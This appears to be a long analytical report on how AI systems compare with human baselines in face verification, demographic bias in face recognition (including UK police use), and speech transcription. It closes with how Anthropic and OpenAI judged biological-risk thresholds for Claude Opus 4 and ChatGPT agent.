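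The listeners were volunteers from varied backgrounds, and a professional transcriber would probably have made fewer errors. Still, a lead of more than nine points in noise is far larger than any margin in the Switchboard dispute. The best systems can now transcribe clearly read English in noise better than ordinary listeners can. The experiment did not compare accents, and the studies that did had no independent human transcripts to compare with the machines' output. Researchers could fill that gap fairly cheaply by hiring several professionals to transcribe the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used, without showing them the existing transcripts, and then measuring their errors separately for each group of speakers.

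## Matching faces better than people on Labeled Faces in the Wild

The first of the human-level claims came in April 2014, ten months before Microsoft's announcement about ImageNet, when two researchers in Hong Kong reported that their program had beaten people at face verification on a test called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The test uses 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 public figures, which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues collected from the web for *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007). Earlier collections mostly came from laboratories, where researchers controlled the lighting, pose and expression. The only condition for this collection was that a standard face-finding program had to detect the face. Because that program works best on faces seen from the front, few people in the collection are looking far to one side.

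The test consists of 6,000 pairs of these photographs, half showing the same person twice and half showing two different people. The pairs are divided into ten sets of 600. A team trains its program on nine sets, tests it on the tenth, repeats this until every set has served as the test, and reports the average accuracy. One percentage point is therefore 60 pairs. Many of the leading teams also trained on large outside collections, which one version of the rules allows if they include nobody from the test.

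### Where the human figure came from

The human baseline was five years older than the claim. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) had ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each pair by how confident they were that it showed the same person, then averaged the ratings. They ran the experiment three times, first with the whole photographs, then with almost everything except the face blacked out, and finally with only the face blacked out.

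| What the workers saw | Accuracy (%) | Errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 99.20 | 48 |
| Tightly cropped face | 97.53 | 148 |
| Everything except the face | 94.27 | 344 |

People who couldn't see the faces at all did much better than the best program reported at the time, which Kumar and colleagues had built and which scored 85.29% using the faces. People could use hair, clothes and setting, and two photographs of the same person sometimes had the same background. Two people picked at random also tend to differ in obvious ways, such as sex or hair colour. Kumar and colleagues concluded that programs should use only the face, since background clues could raise their scores on this test without helping them anywhere else. The 97.53% that people scored on cropped faces then became the usual figure to beat.

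This baseline is odd in two respects. First, it averages ten ratings from different workers, which cancels many individual mistakes, so a single worker would probably have scored lower. Second, some workers knew some of the faces. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues (2016), in a survey also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, say that people had an "unfair advantage" because many of the photographs show celebrities, whereas programs may not train on anyone in the test. The Hong Kong researchers instead assumed that the workers were comparing strangers, so they thought the figure understated human ability. Kumar and colleagues did not record which faces the workers recognised, so nobody can settle the point from their data.

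### DeepFace and GaussianFace

Facebook's program came first and fell just short of human accuracy. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a neural network trained on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 Facebook users. The program first locates points such as the corners of the eyes, fits them to a three-dimensional model of a head, and redraws the face as if it were looking straight at the camera. The network then reduces the redrawn face to a list of numbers. It was trained to use these numbers to identify which of the 4,030 users a photograph showed, but it can also produce a list for a stranger's face. The program compares the lists for two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. When the photographs were given only a flat alignment instead of being redrawn, the network's accuracy fell to 94.3%, and with no alignment it fell to 87.9%.

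A combination of several such networks reached 97.35%, which is 0.18 points below the human figure for cropped faces, or about 11 pairs out of 6,000. Taigman and colleagues give a standard error of 0.25 points, or 15 pairs, for their own score, so the program and the crowd performed about equally well. The researchers were suitably modest in describing DeepFace as "closely approaching human performance".

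Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, made the stronger claim. Their program used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that lets the data determine how complicated the model should be, rather than a deep neural network. They trained it on pairs from four other collections of faces as well as on the test's own training pairs. The extra variety accounted for much of its success; adding all four collections raised one version's score from 89.33% to 97.79%.

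The full GaussianFace program scored 98.52%, or about 89 errors, which was 59 fewer than the crowd had made on cropped faces but 41 more than it had made on whole photographs. If the pairs are roughly independent, the standard error of the first gap is about 0.25 percentage points. The program's lead of 0.99 points is about four times that, so luck is not a plausible explanation, though it was for Microsoft's and Google's leads on ImageNet. The program's deficit of 0.68 points against people who saw the whole photograph is also more than three standard errors. Cropping allows a fairer comparison of how well people and programs read faces, but it is a less fair measure of how well people can tell who is in a photograph, because they can normally see the person's hair.

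Lu and Tang acknowledged that surpassing human performance "may only be symbolically significant". They pointed out that people are much better with faces they know and also use the neck and shoulders. They added that programs had already beaten people under good conditions in several earlier studies, so beating them in a particular setting was "not that difficult".

Programs soon outscored people on this test, whichever human figure was used. In 2015, Google's FaceNet scored 99.63%, with 22 errors, but Learned-Miller and colleagues found that five of those were mistakes in the answer key. That left 17 real errors, compared with the crowd's 48 on whole photographs, at most a handful of which could be due to the key. By the end of that year the best reported score was 99.77%. This left little room for improvement, because a program that is always right should score only about 99.9% with the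 errors in the key. The home page of *Labeled Faces in the Wild* now lists seven wrongly labelled pairs, including one of two different men named Jim O'Brien.

### What 3,000 pairs of strangers can show

Suppose a program had made no errors at all. It would still be hard to say how it would do in a police search or at a border, because those uses depend on a very low false match rate and the test has only 3,000 pairs of different people. If a program's true false match rate is *f*, its chance of getting all 3,000 right is

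$$(1-f)^{3000}$$

A program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of making no false matches on Labeled Faces in the Wild, so a perfect score can't rule out that error rate at the usual 95% level of confidence. If someone used that program to compare one photograph with a million strangers, it would return about 1,000 false matches. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require a program to judge about three million pairs of different people without a mistake.

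False matches also make it hard to pick out the right person. In an example from Learned-Miller and colleagues, a program with 99% accuracy checks an office visitor's photograph against 901 people on file, and matches it to the right person and nine others. The researchers think it would be impressive if the program could then pick the right person half the time, but even then it would identify only 50% of visitors.

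The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the strangers in the test as typical of the people a program will meet. The test pairs different people at random, and another research team, quoted on the test's home page, observed that almost all of these pairs are "quite easy to distinguish". Someone who wants to use another person's passport, however, will choose one whose owner he resembles. The research team had people pick out 3,000 pairs of similar-looking strangers to replace the random ones.

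The test's creators themselves warn on its home page that verification results are very hard to extrapolate to searches. They add that the collection has very few children or people over 80, relatively few women, and hardly any members of many ethnic groups, so it can't show whether error rates differ between groups. It also has few images with poor lighting, extreme poses or low resolution. They say they published it to help research and "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

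### Two harder tests

*Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) describes a program that Megvii, the Chinese company behind the Face++ recognition service, trained on web photographs of celebrities. It scored 99.50% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 30 errors, which was the best result at the time and better than either human figure. Megvii then tested it on photographs of Chinese people, assembled to imitate a real identity check. To keep impostors out, they set the cut-off to allow only one false match in 100,000. At that setting, the program recognised 66% of the genuine pairs, so a bank using it would have turned away about a third of its honest customers.

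They wrote that the "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems". This was partly because of the strict cut-off, which the benchmark had never required, and partly because of distribution shift. The celebrities in the training photographs were mostly young, smiling and wearing makeup, and few of them appeared at different ages. In an identity check, the two photographs may be many years apart.

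Zhou and colleagues also had people judge the pairs that the program had got wrong. People solved 90% of these pairs, averaged over ten sets of answers, and the researchers concluded that the program was still far from human level. That may well be right, but this experiment can't support it, because the program scores zero on its own failures by definition and anyone who got a single pair right would beat it. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the program's correct answers people would have got wrong. Many of the failures were probably genuine matches that the program missed because of its strict cut-off. A person inclined to answer "same" would solve most of those, even if they couldn't keep impostors out.

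Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) at the University of Washington tested searches directly in *The MegaFace Benchmark*. They collected a million faces, belonging to at least 690,000 people, from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They hid one photograph of a known person among these strangers, gave a program another photograph of the same person, and checked whether it ranked the hidden one as the closest match. The known people were either celebrities or members of a group photographed at many ages, with some photographs taken more than 40 years apart.

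The leading programs all found the right celebrity more than 95% of the time when the collection included only ten strangers, a test the researchers treat as equivalent to Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table shows their success rates with a million strangers.

| Program | Training photographs | Celebrities found (%) | People found across ages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (Google) | over 500 million | 70.5 | 74.6 |
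| NTechLab, large version | 18.4 million | 73.3 | 52.7 |
| FaceAll | 839,000 | 64.8 | 25.0 |
| NTechLab, small version | 494,000 | 58.2 | 29.2 |
| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59.4 | 12.3 |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

The photographs of the celebrities were the same in both conditions, so the fall came entirely from the number of strangers. A rough model shows why it was so steep. For the right photograph to come first, every stranger has to look less similar than it does. If each of *N* strangers independently has a chance *q* of looking more similar, the program succeeds with probability

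$$(1-q)^N$$

With *q* at one in a million, the program is almost certain to succeed against ten strangers but succeeds only 37% of the time against a million. The small test therefore can't distinguish a good program from one good enough for a large search. Programs that all scored above 95% on the small test were up to 40 points apart against a million strangers, and more than 60 points apart on people photographed at different ages.

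These results are from 2015, and the spread in the table suggests that larger training collections would help. They qualify the human-level claim by showing that a system could score close to 100% and still fail at least a quarter of the time on a task that many readers would have assumed the score covered.

An earlier version of the same project, from May 2015, also tested people. In *MegaFace*, Miller, Brossard and colleagues (2015) asked Mechanical Turk workers to find 100 celebrities, each among 10,000 strangers. Since nobody can rank 10,000 faces, the researchers split the task into two steps. Workers first looked at pages of ten pairs and clicked on any that seemed to show the same person. Others then saw the original photograph with two of the remaining candidates and chose the better match, and the researchers ranked the candidates by these choices. The right face came first 23.9%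 of the time. In that version of the test, FaceNet ranked the right face first 75% of the time among a million strangers.

The machine's large lead rests on a weak human baseline. The workers' choices put the right face among the top ten of 10,000 candidates 91% of the time, so they failed mainly at the last step, where the remaining faces were the most alike. No worker saw all the candidates together. In the first round they earned a tenth of a cent per pair, which gave them little reason to look closely. Their results, like those of the vendor that transcribed Microsoft's telephone calls, show how people perform in cheap, quick work. The researchers left the human experiment out of the December version.

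The experiment offers some evidence on whether familiarity helps people match faces. Miller and colleagues chose 50 of the most famous people in their collection and 50 of the least famous. At a false match rate of 0.2%, the workers recognised 43.6% of the genuine pairs for the most famous group and 39.4% for the least famous, so knowing a face seems to have helped a little. All 100 were celebrities, though, so the gap between a well-known face and a stranger's could be larger.

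### Better human baselines

Programs had beaten people at matching faces before 2014. In 2007, O'Toole and colleagues compared seven programs with people on pairs of unfamiliar faces photographed under different lighting. All but one of the programs did better than people on the easy pairs, and three did better on the hard ones, according to Blanton, Allen and colleagues (2016), *A Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy on Unconstrained Image Sets*. Kumar and colleagues borrowed O'Toole's procedure for measuring human performance. In 2014, programs could beat people on ordinary news photographs for the first time.

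Blanton and colleagues moved on to harder pictures, using IJB-A, a collection of photographs and videos of 500 people. Because workers had located the faces by hand, the collection includes heads turned fully to the side, which a face-finding program would have missed. The researchers also made the pairs of different people harder to tell apart by choosing people of the same sex and similar skin tone. Each comparison could include up to six pictures of each person. Five workers in the United States and five in India judged each one, and the researchers averaged their answers.

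At every false match rate tested, the crowd recognised far more of the genuine pairs than either a commercial program or a neural network did. People did equally well with indoor and outdoor pictures, while both programs did worse with outdoor ones. People had more trouble as the head turned further away, or when something covered the nose or mouth.

Some of the crowd's lead came from the study's design. The researchers used the correct answers to exclude every worker who was right 60% of the time or less, although this removed only 3% of the answers. Blanton and colleagues also acknowledge that their network did worse on Labeled Faces in the Wild than the leading programs, which they attribute to a smaller training set and a missing training step. The study is good evidence that people cope well with difficult photographs, but weaker evidence that they were better than the best machines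 of 2016.

All of these baselines come from online workers, who are neither trained nor selected for the task. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested people who compare faces for a living. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), an article from the University of New South Wales, describes them. Forensic examiners write reports on faces for use in court. Reviewers make quicker decisions, for instance on visa applications. "Super-recognisers" have an unusual natural ability, and London's Metropolitan Police has used people like them to identify faces. The researchers also tested students and fingerprint examiners, who are experts at a different kind of matching, for comparison.

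On a deliberately difficult test, the forensic face examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were all more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and the students, though individual scores varied widely. Four neural networks built between 2015 and 2017 were given the same test. Each new generation did better, and the most recent scored above the median face examiner. As on ImageNet, the date when machines reached "human level" depends on which people they are compared with. They passed the students first and the typical face examiner later, all within about two years.

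That last result is much stronger than the one from 2014, because the people were specialists and the pairs were hard. Networks have been improving for nine years since then, so a current one would probably beat most examiners on the same test. Machines also lead at searching large collections, if only because people are too slow. At ten seconds per face, a person would need almost four months, without sleep, to look through a million. The comparison is least certain for pictures like those in IJB-A, with faces turned away or partly covered. The crowd beat two programs there, but those programs are now at least ten years old, so the result is weak evidence of how people would compare with a current system.

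Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging several examiners' ratings was more accurate than relying on individual examiners, and that it helped the weaker ones most. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best network's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. Blanton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding people's confidence ratings to a program's scores also improved accuracy. Both results suggest that people and programs make mistakes on different pairs of faces, so even a program that beats the typical examiner may do better with an examiner's help.

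## Face recognition errors across demographic groups and in police use

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of the people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset are male and 83.5% are white. The paper's own study is the best-known evidence that face analysis programs work less well for dark-skinned women. It tested gender classification, though people often cite it as a finding about face recognition.

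### Guessing a person's sex

Buolamwini and Gebru tested *gender classification*, in which a program labels the person in a single photograph male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In spring 2017, they ran the portraits through commercial products from three companies.

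| Error rate (%) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product had an average error rate of 6.3%, but it mislabelled one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Skin tone can't be the whole explanation, since Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

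The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where photo quality was consistent. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker women. The South African set includes only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as 10%, which is still less than half the rate for darker women.

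Matching identities is a different task, because the program compares two photographs instead of labelling one. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people had widely used *Gender Shades* and a similar study to condemn face recognition, though neither study had tested it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru had left identification and verification to future work.

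### Matching identities

Grother and his colleagues at the standards agency NIST carried out the missing test, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and images from immigration benefit applications, visa applications and border crossings.

For many algorithms, the false match rate differed between groups by a factor of 10, and for some by more than 100. On the application photographs, the rate was usually highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests the gaps depend partly on whose faces a developer trains on. The rate was two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

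False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. In the mugshots, which police take with standard equipment and lighting, Black people had the lowest rate of any group. In the border photographs, which were taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have the highest. Better photography can therefore reduce false non-matches, but the large gaps in false matches appeared even in excellent portraits.

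Grother and colleagues also cite a government study that measured how much easier it is for a program to tell strangers apart when they are paired at random, as in Labeled Faces in the Wild. When the study's researchers instead paired strangers of the same age, sex and race, a leading program's false match rate rose about a hundredfold.

Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. Among the programs that search a database, several had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, including one from the French company Idemia and one from NEC that was, on many measures, the most accurate in the test. The researchers expect more accurate programs to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors of every kind, but they don't present this as a rule. They note that developers had competed mainly to reduce missed matches. A program can miss few matches and still confuse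 strangers from one group more often than strangers from another.

### One cut-off for everyone

Nobody has to write a rule about race or sex for these gaps to arise. Suppose that a program's similarity scores for pairs of strangers in group *g* follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With a cut-off at *T*, the group's false match rate is

$$\text{FMR}_g = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu_g}{\sigma}\right)$$

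where Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If the cut-off is four standard deviations above the mean for one group, about 3 pairs of strangers in 100,000 will match by mistake. If another group's scores average one standard deviation higher, perhaps because the program has seen few such faces and has not learned what distinguishes them, the rate at the same cut-off is about 135 in 100,000. A modest shift in the scores has produced a 43-fold gap.

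A stricter cut-off reduces false matches for both groups but increases the ratio between their rates. With the cut-off one standard deviation above the first group's mean, the rates are 16% and 50%, a ratio of only three.

If one group's photographs score higher both when they show the same person and when they show different people, that group will have fewer missed matches and more false ones. Grother and colleagues cite a study that found this combination when it compared African American with white faces. A separate cut-off for each group could equalise the false match rates, but the program would first have to guess which group a person belonged to, and *Gender Shades* gives reason to distrust such guesses. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that most systems cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

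NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now compares each algorithm's false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes, at a cut-off that gives the algorithm an overall rate of 3 in 100,000. For searches, NIST reports the false alarm rate, the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that return a match anyway. Its guide to those results, updated in December 2025, gives examples with very different gaps between groups. In one, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is 19 times the European rate, and in a third, no group exceeds three times that rate.

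NIST warns that these figures partly depend on how many people from each group are in the database, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The test database holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, adjusting for group size reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. Some algorithms currently in NIST's tables therefore still have large gaps, though buyers can use the tables to avoid those algorithms.

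### The British police database

Police in the United Kingdom had been using a program with such a gap. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, describes a test of Cognitec's search program.

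The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When a volunteer's photograph was in the collection, the program ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed the matching photographs, repeated the searches at different cut-offs and counted false alarms.

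| Cut-off | Right person found (%) | False alarms, white (%) | Asian (%) | Black (%) | Black women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a cut-off of 0.80, the false alarm rate for Black volunteers was almost 140 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself, as it would if a single volunteer accounted for all the white false alarms. The ratio was about ten at 0.75, where there were many more errors, and a little over four at 0.70. The gap is real at all three settings, and the ratio grows as the cut-off becomes stricter, as the simple model predicts. The gap falls mainly on women, since Black men had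 a false alarm rate of only 0.4% at 0.80.

A false match puts at risk a stranger whose picture is in the database, not the person in the crime-scene photograph. To see who these strangers would be, the National Physical Laboratory weighted its searches to match the demographics of people police arrest. At a cut-off of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the top-ranked false matches, although the arrest figures imply that only 7% of searches were for Asian men. For Black women the figures were 9% and 1%, and for white men 29% and 69%. The calculation assumes a database with equal numbers from each group. A real database with more white people would produce more false matches to white people, and one with 19 million photographs would produce more false matches overall.

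The Home Office's summary does not give the cut-off the police used, but it says the program found the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, which suggests a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 would have removed every false alarm in the test, but the program would then have missed 8% of the people it was looking for overall and 17% of the Black men. It would probably have missed more on blurred pictures. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had successfully lobbied against a fix because it produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)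 calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

The police were also using old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. In slides with data up to 2026, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains" in the technology and lists using a legacy algorithm as a risk.

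The police responded to the test by reissuing their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The laboratory tested the new algorithm too, and the Home Office reported that it had settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office was describing it as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). This is a stronger claim, because a sizeable gap can fail to reach statistical significance in a test with a few hundred volunteers. The laboratory did not call even the old program's differences at 0.85 significant, though 1.2% of searches for Black women produced a false alarm and none of those for white people did. NIST tested Idemia's 2019 search algorithm on far more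 photographs and detected no gap, which is better evidence that the replacement will be an improvement, although the police may be getting a different version.

Police forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027, more than a year after the government published the test. In its November announcement, the government also promised a law on police use of face recognition, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules.

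### Lookalikes and poor photographs

The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face with eyes open, unlike many pictures from security cameras. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) tried to imitate police work more closely. They gave a program a photograph of a "suspect" and a line-up of six portraits, one of the same person and five of the people the program rated most similar. The program was right if it picked the suspect. The researchers tested two well-known networks, FaceNet and the newer ArcFace, on real photographs and on computer-generated faces, whose pose and lighting they could control.

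According to the abstract, accuracy fell from more than 95% to as low as 65%. Most of the fall came from the lookalikes rather than from poor images, the usual explanation. On good computer-generated portraits, FaceNet's accuracy was 94.9% when the other five people looked less like the suspect and 75.5% when they were the closest matches available. Sunglasses or masks, a turned head and low light together reduced it to 63.1%. ArcFace did much better, scoring 95.6% on the good portraits and 88.4% with all three problems. On real photographs, before the researchers degraded them, ArcFace scored 82.7% and FaceNet 73.1%.

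Choosing lookalikes by the program's own measure makes the test harder, but a search of a large database also returns the faces that the program rates as most similar to the suspect's. The results are less informative about how programs compare with people, since nobody gave the line-ups to human judges. FaceNet also dates from 2015, so its scores are a poor guide to what police could buy now.

The study adds some evidence that more accurate programs have smaller gaps between groups. FaceNet was right on 81.0% of white faces, 76.0% of Black faces and 74.1% of all others. ArcFace scored between 95.5% and 96.6% on all three groups.

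### From a match to an arrest

In 2020, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man named Robert Williams after face recognition software mistakenly matched him to a surveillance image. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that the police later blamed the image's poor quality. But the police had searched with that image and then arrested the man the software matched to it.

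False matches are a normal result when investigators search a face database. They often set no minimum similarity score and ask for a fixed number of candidates, say 50. If the person they want isn't in the database, all 50 will be false matches, however good the program is. Grother and colleagues conclude that, in this kind of search, differences in the algorithm's false match rate hardly matter and the outcome depends on the people who review the list.

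A live system instead compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers only when a score exceeds the cut-off. In London in 2024, such a system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, as a suspect, and officers stopped him in a way he called intimidating and aggressive. The officers, not the program, were responsible for their conduct during the stop. Canmetin and colleagues also cite an independent review of the London police's live trials, which could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. A program with a low false match rate can still produce such a result if it scans large crowds that contain very few wanted people.

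The Home Office has relied on human review as its main safeguard. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each match, and they are supposed to find other evidence before acting. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported on how this worked in practice for searches made after a crime, excluding live cameras. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match, and in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on one and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred pictures and with pictures containing several faces.

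### The other-race effect

Defenders of the technology can reply that people have the same weakness. Most people are worse at recognising faces of other races than faces of their own, which psychologists call the *other-race effect*. *Evaluating automatic face recognition systems with human benchmarks* (Phillips and O'Toole, 2015) describes a similar effect in machines, and Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier work in which Western and Asian programs each did better on faces from their own region. An eyewitness or an officer comparing photographs by eye is therefore not a neutral alternative to a program.

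Researchers do not know in general whether people or machines have the larger gap. The hundredfold differences in NIST's results can't settle the question, because they occur at cut-offs where a program wrongly matches only a few pairs in 100,000. To test a person at that level, researchers would need them to judge 100,000 pairs to observe about three errors, which would take roughly 280 hours at ten seconds a pair. At the looser settings where researchers can test people, the ratio between a program's error rates for different groups would also be much smaller. A fair comparison would give both the same pairs and set the program's cut-off so that its overall false match rate equalled the human one. People now seem likely to have a larger gap than the best programs, whose gaps NIST could not detect on millions of photographs. Compared with a program like the one the British police were using,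 people could have a larger or smaller gap.

The reply also weakens the case for relying on human review. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy varies with their own race and sex and with those of the people photographed. The Cognitec program made the most mistakes on Black women, and a reviewer who finds it hard to tell Black women apart will be least able to catch those mistakes. Reviewers from several backgrounds could partly make up for one another's weaknesses, but a single algorithm has the same weakness in all 25,000 searches a month.

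## Declaring biological-risk thresholds crossed

In 2025, two AI developers put stronger safeguards on a new model because it might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic did this in May for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. Each company acted because it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold for those safeguards, and neither claimed that it had. Both relied partly on comparisons with human experts, which had several of the same weaknesses as the earlier comparisons on photographs, speech and faces.

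### Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic sorted its models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and it had released all earlier ones under ASL-2. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as a science degree, to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, adds that a model also needed them if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. ASL-3 therefore applied unless the company could show that a model was weak enough for ASL-2.

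Anthropic's report on the model lists the tests the company ran and the results it would have found worrying. The table covers the main biological tests.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial with people | acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | concern ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
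| Virology Capabilities Test | expert average of 22.1% | above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | better than experts on at least 27 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | human level on all four | on three |

These results are inconclusive. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on only one of the virology tasks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, although Anthropic had judged it safe for ASL-2. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, but Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable.

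In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, but every participant made critical errors.

An uplift of 2.53 is below Anthropic's line of 2.8, so on a literal reading the trial had cleared the model. Anthropic instead called the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, and the numbers support that. The company gives a margin of 13 points on both averages. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is about 4.3 points, and the standard error of the ratio is roughly

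$$2.53 \times \sqrt{\left(\frac{4.3}{63}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{4.3}{25}\right)^2} \approx 0.47$$

The 95% range then runs from about 1.6 to 3.5. If the 13 points are already standard errors, the range is much wider. Either way, a trial this small couldn't show that the uplift was below 2.8.

The upper line was five times the internet group's score, which would be 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, and in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that such a trial may be of limited value if outsiders can't examine its methods.

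Anthropic had decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model before it had these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it expected a later model to need the safeguards soon, and wanted to have them ready and learn from early mistakes in using them. The tests then gave it more reason to do so. Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of them, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The company kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same release, under ASL-2. People using Sonnet 4 in the uplift trial had scored 42%. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing Opus 4 and might remove the new protections if they proved unnecessary.

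### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology was a model that "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent met this threshold but would treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI's earlier models had been "on the cusp" of the threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor, but OpenAI thought that several together could bring a model to the threshold.

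The choice of human baseline greatly affected how capable the models looked. On one set of multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge, every model tested beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On 108 written questions about faulty laboratory protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%, and all the models did worse than both.

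A third test had 350 virology questions, on which humans averaged 40%. ChatGPT agent beat that average but did no better than earlier models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not treated as High capability, also beat the human average.

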